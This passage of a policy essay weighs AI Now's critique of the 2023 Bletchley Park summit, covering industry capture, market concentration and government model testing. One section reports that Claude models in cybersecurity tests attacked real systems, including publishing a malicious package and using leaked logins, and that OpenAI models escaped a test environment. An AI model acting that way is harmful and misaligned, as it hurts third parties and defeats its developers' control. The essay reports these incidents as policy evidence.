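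A year later, the first full edition of the scientific report also covered present-day harms. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had 13 sections on particular risks, including bias, privacy, the environment, copyright and market concentration. Several people who had criticised the summit from inside worked on it. Raji and Okolo were among the writers, and Marda, Nelson and Schaake were senior advisers.

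The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is narrower. It has eight sections instead of 13, and none of those five subjects is still a separate topic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explained that they now wanted to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier, where the least is known, and to complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. They kept a section on jobs and added one on human autonomy, which covers the effects of AI companions on lonely people. The report still covers some well-documented harms, such as fraud and fake intimate images.

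The British government, and then the report's writers, chose three times in just over two years to handle extreme risks themselves and leave bias to somebody else. There is a sensible case for dividing the work this way, because a report that covers everything may add little on subjects that other researchers already know well. Still, AI Now's warning fits this later pattern better than it fits the summit itself, where bias was at least on the programme.

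### Are the extreme risks still speculative?

In 2023 it was fair to call the extreme risks speculative, and even Sunak thought loss of control was unlikely. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection AI, a company in the testing agreement, said at the summit that he knew of no evidence that models the size of GPT-4 posed any significant catastrophic harm. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that existing systems still could not cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant skills.

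That summer, AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during safety tests. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four such incidents involving its Claude models. The company had given the models hacking exercises and told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. When Anthropic's researchers re-ran parts of the exercise with stronger hints that the targets were real, the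 model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had not caught the problem in its pre-release checks. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Anthropic called the behaviour reckless and the incidents serious, but found no sign that the models had hidden what they did or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The company had also told them to hack and had removed the safeguards used in its customers' versions. Because it was judging its own products, it arranged for METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate as well. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed a similar problem, in which several of its models had escaped from an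 isolated test environment.

What Anthropic described was a loss of control under the summit organisers' broad definition, which covered any advanced system acting against its makers' intentions. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that nobody can control and that people have no clear way of bringing back under control, and nothing in Anthropic's account comes close to that. Human extinction remains a forecast, but critics can no longer accurately call the whole subject speculative, as they could in 2023, because real companies have had intruders in their systems.

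The AI Security Institute, founded at the summit, has helped to supply the evidence. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. This supports the summit organisers' argument that governments needed to be able to examine models for themselves.

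Some harms don't fit neatly into either side's categories. Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people now use AI companion apps, and that a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed a relative's delusions or encouraged a suicide.

If the allegations are true, these are present-day harms from the kind of general-purpose model the summit was about. A government tester checking whether a model helps with bioweapons or cyber-attacks would probably miss them, because the damage depends on who is using the chatbot and their state of mind. Kak's demand that evaluators study AI where people use it applies as much to the most advanced models as to the older systems in her examples.

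## Did the summit serve the AI companies and overlook their power?

Kak told the leaders on 2 November that her "one simple point" was that there was a risk that a few private companies would tighten their hold on the economy and social institutions. This was AI Now's central objection to the summit, and inviting more people or adding a session on bias would not have addressed it.

### Bigger models, fewer companies

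Kak began with an assumption she kept hearing at the summit, that larger models will be more capable and that companies will inevitably build them. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data. Nvidia had a near-monopoly on the chips; Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the cloud; and the big platforms owned datasets that nobody else could get. Each increase in scale therefore makes everyone else more dependent on the same few companies. A government that plans for ever larger models without asking whether AI has to develop that way is also planning for those companies to grow.

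Kak thought this harmed innovation and national security and deepened global inequality. She cited warnings from the heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Bank of England about single points of failure in finance. If many banks rely on the same model or cloud provider, one fault can hit them all at once. She worried most about democracy, because companies this large also influence the politicians who are supposed to control them. She blamed slow regulators for letting the same companies grow rich by collecting people's data.

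The organisers accepted much of AI Now's economic argument. Clifford argued for a summit partly because the cost of new models was soaring, and he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that very few companies had the capital, talent and data to build them. He concluded that governments should examine those companies closely, while Kak wanted governments to ask why there were so few.

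In December 2023 she made the argument at greater length in *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, an MIT Technology Review article written with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder and by then president of the messaging service Signal. They wrote that almost every start-up and research lab trains its systems on computers owned by Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and relies on the same companies to reach customers. Many start-ups license a large company's model and put their own name on it.

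Their main example was OpenAI, whose board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November and reinstated him within days. Microsoft then gained a non-voting seat on the board, but the three thought its real leverage came from its deal with OpenAI. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *Silicon Landlords*, they explained that OpenAI had licensed its models exclusively to Microsoft in exchange for computing power. If even the maker of ChatGPT needed such a deal, smaller developers had little hope of independence.

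This is good evidence of dependence, but it has little bearing on the summit. The cost of training had concentrated the industry before Sunak called the summit, and would have continued to do so without it. To blame the summit, AI Now also has to show that the companies shaped it to serve their interests or that its results strengthened them.

### Did the companies set the agenda?

Kak told Perrigo (2023), TIME's correspondent at Bletchley Park, that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and that the summit reflected it in many ways. Regulatory capture means that policy serves the industry it is meant to govern. Her charge combines three claims that need different evidence: that companies shaped the agenda, that they gained from the outcome, and that the summit ignored their power.

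The government was close to the industry, but that doesn't show who wrote the summit's agenda, because a government that wants investment has its own reasons to be friendly. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told technology leaders at a reception in Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". Whittaker told Perrigo that ministers were using the wartime glamour of Bletchley Park to cover their attempt to get close to American AI companies.

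Research on how AI companies influence policy gives Kak some support. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February of that year. They showed the experts a list of ways industries influence governments and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other item, including direct lobbying. An expert at a British think tank said companies held workshops for policymakers that framed certain risks as the important ones. Kak thought something very similar had happened before the summit.

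The study is limited evidence about Bletchley Park because it concerned American policy, the sample was small, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also define capture more strictly than Kak did. They count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy against the public interest, and most of their interviewees did not think this had happened to American policy. By this standard, Kak's verdict was premature on the day the summit ended, because the summit had produced only a statement, some promises and plans for more work.

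*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies can capture policy, including lobbying, hiring former officials and persuading governments to adopt the industry's framing. The researchers looked for these in 100 news articles, 75 of which were Reuters reports from around the British, South Korean and French summits. They found at least one in all but 11 of the Reuters reports, with about two per article around the first two summits and about three around the French one.

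These numbers are less impressive than they look. Two people read each article separately and at first chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100, then settled the rest by discussion. The list also includes breaches of copyright and privacy law, which are serious but are not what most people mean by capture. The British period runs to February 2024 and includes the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act, so it doesn't cover the summit alone. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture there is.

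*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American policy proposals and requests for information about AI, and found evidence against this. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. Companies may not need better-sourced comments, though, because they have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, as Tran and colleagues note. The Bletchley Park summit, where company heads met ministers in private, was more like those channels than like a public consultation.

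Perrigo also found the companies divided over whether developers should publish their models for anyone to use, and Clifford told MPs that he had wanted the French company Mistral at the summit because it favoured publication. The companies very probably influenced which dangers ministers worried about, since Sunak cited their warnings. But nobody has shown that they controlled the agenda, and "complete" capture was an exaggeration.

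### Did they gain from it?

In the classic account of regulatory capture, established companies support strict rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them. Clifford addressed this objection in a post quoted by Tech Monitor, saying he was not letting the technology giants "pull up the drawbridge". He argued that companies building potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, and that those with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

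Clifford developed the point when the Conservative MP Katherine Fletcher asked about small businesses. He argued that a small firm will not train a model costing hundreds of millions of dollars. It will build a product on a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and it needs to know that the developer has made that model safe. In his view, testing the developers' models puts the burden on the companies best able to carry it. He therefore rejected the charge of capture outright.

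An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues had a good answer to the classic account, in which regulation shields incumbents from new competitors. The economist thought it made little sense to worry about regulatory barriers when a single training run might cost a billion dollars, because that cost alone keeps newcomers out.

But rules can also serve an industry by being weak. Most of Wei's interviewees feared weak or absent regulation more than rules that kept out competitors. Seen this way, the companies did well at Bletchley Park, because they accepted tests they could later refuse and no government threatened them with a law. Clifford also told MPs that testing would reassure the public and so help businesses adopt AI, which means more customers for the companies being tested. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about safety can steer oversight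 towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

AI Now's own remedy carries a similar risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI invite capture, because they end up depending on the dominant companies for expertise. Kak partly agreed, having warned that regulation on the industry's terms would entrench it. In Britain, the more immediate result was no new rules for frontier AI.

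### Was concentration ignored?

Summit participants did discuss the companies' power. When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked where agreement had been hardest, Clifford named the gap between "AI takers and AI makers" as one of the big unanswered questions. He said it had "come up a lot" in substance, with participants asking where poorer countries fit in and whether such market concentration was right, "and, if not, what do we do about it?"

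The Bletchley Declaration does not mention competition, and neither the testing agreement nor the new institute dealt with it. Mian said this was because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, was already studying AI models and would soon get stronger powers over digital markets. Kak had herself praised the CMA's work, along with a request in President Biden's executive order that the Federal Trade Commission consider rules on competition in AI, but she complained that this momentum was building "outside of this room".

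She was right about that. She told the leaders that the summit had "under-emphasized" the link between scale and concentration, which is easier to defend than a claim that nobody mentioned it. The civil society communiqué's signatories had made a related point, warning in a passage quoted in the Deccan Herald that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI's risks could concentrate power further.

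### What became of the testing promise

Kak called the move towards independent testing "great to see", but said an agreement between companies would stay "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national rules. She asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits, and whether the testers would have enough money, access and legal protection to be independent. She also said a company should not be able to release a system widely until it had shown that it had dealt with the risks the tests found.

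It was also unclear how much of the agreement was new. Sunak had announced in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models, and Perrigo noted that he did not explain what the November agreement added. Clifford's evidence to MPs partly answers this. The new agreement covered more companies and governments, while officials were still turning the three earlier promises into contracts, which he called "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets and security questions involved. The companies had already agreed not to record the testers' questions and use them in later models.

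Kak's warning held up in the first months. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their upcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its latest models in March without such a test. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-deployment testing. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

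Access then improved without any change in the law. By the end of 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the findings. The companies had worked out how to provide access, and perhaps found the testers useful.

The next dispute was about Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by Pause AI, accusing the company of breaking promises it had made at the Seoul summit, but they had no power to penalise it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, but told TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute only after releasing it.

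The institute was still testing leading models in 2026, including Claude Mythos 5, so the agreement has lasted longer than the word "fragile" might suggest. Clifford's belief that the companies were acting in good faith has held up fairly well too. But Britain has never had a way to make the companies cooperate. They decide when testers see a model, and nobody can stop a release because of what the testers find.

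### Rules in Britain and America

The committee had asked for a small AI bill in the autumn of 2023, but the government left it out of its legislative programme. Mian told MPs that officials had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clark then asked whether the Electoral Commission could deal with deepfakes in the coming elections, and Mian could not tell him. Clark said it would be a "bizarre" coincidence if no regulator's powers needed changing.

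Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, it delayed the bill, which Birhane and colleagues list as an example of governments weakening oversight. Two years later, there is still no such law. According to Business Quarter, the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated in late 2026 that agreement on international principles should come first, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a bill.

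The United States started with firmer rules. Biden's order, signed two days before the summit, required companies to tell the government when they were training potentially dangerous models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 he ordered a new framework, described as voluntary, for giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

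It soon looked less voluntary. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article treats the result as licensing in practice.

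These interventions are hard to explain by industry capture alone, because a government controlled by the industry would be unlikely to take a leading company's best products off the market. They also differ from what Kak asked for, which was rules made by lawmakers who answer to the public. The administration acted at its own discretion and, as The Information reported in November, refused to release information about the framework.

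The latest American measures again raise the question of who pays the testers. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The agreement implements voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump in September. An auditor hired by the company it is checking has an obvious reason to be lenient. Kak raised this problem in 2023 when she asked whether evaluators had the right incentives. It is too early to say how the auditors will behave.

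### Who holds the power now

The best British figures on concentration come from the CMA, which found in July 2025, after a long investigation into cloud computing, that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. The investigators concluded that competition was not working well and recommended that the CMA consider using its new powers over digital markets against both companies. Mian had been right that another body would look at the problem, but the regulator did not identify it until almost two years after the summit, and any remedy had to wait for another investigation.

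AI talent has also moved towards the companies. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies showing that the share of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences with an author from a large technology company rose from 13 per cent in 2008–09 to 47 per cent in 2018–19. In the United States and Canada, 21 per cent of new PhDs in AI-related fields went into industry in 2004, and 70 per cent in 2020. Both trends were well advanced before the summit. They matter for testing because a government that wants its own experts has to hire from the same small pool.

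In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, AI Now wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection had looked like possible challengers to the established companies in 2023. Two years later, it counted six main players: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic.

The institute had also become more hostile to the technology itself. In 2023 Kak had asked for better testing and enforceable rules. *Artificial Power* focuses on whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society and dismisses the question of whether ChatGPT is useful. Its "zero trust" policy programme would ban the most harmful uses of AI, regulate systems at every stage and stop companies from evaluating themselves. The report relies even more on trade unions, and describes organising workers as the clearest way to protect people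 and institutions.

In its report, AI Now described the industry as a bubble, with enormous losses and no profitable uses in sight, but also as a power so entrenched that only a broad political movement could dislodge it. Its answer to this tension is that the risk is unevenly spread. A start-up may fail when its money runs out, while the companies that own the data centres collect rent from everyone in the meantime and still own them afterwards.

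The list of six supports AI Now's argument, though not quite in the form Kak and her colleagues gave it in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic now build some of the most capable models in the world, so they are more than small firms that depend on larger ones. Newcomers can reach the top of the industry, but these two did it with money and computing power from companies already there.
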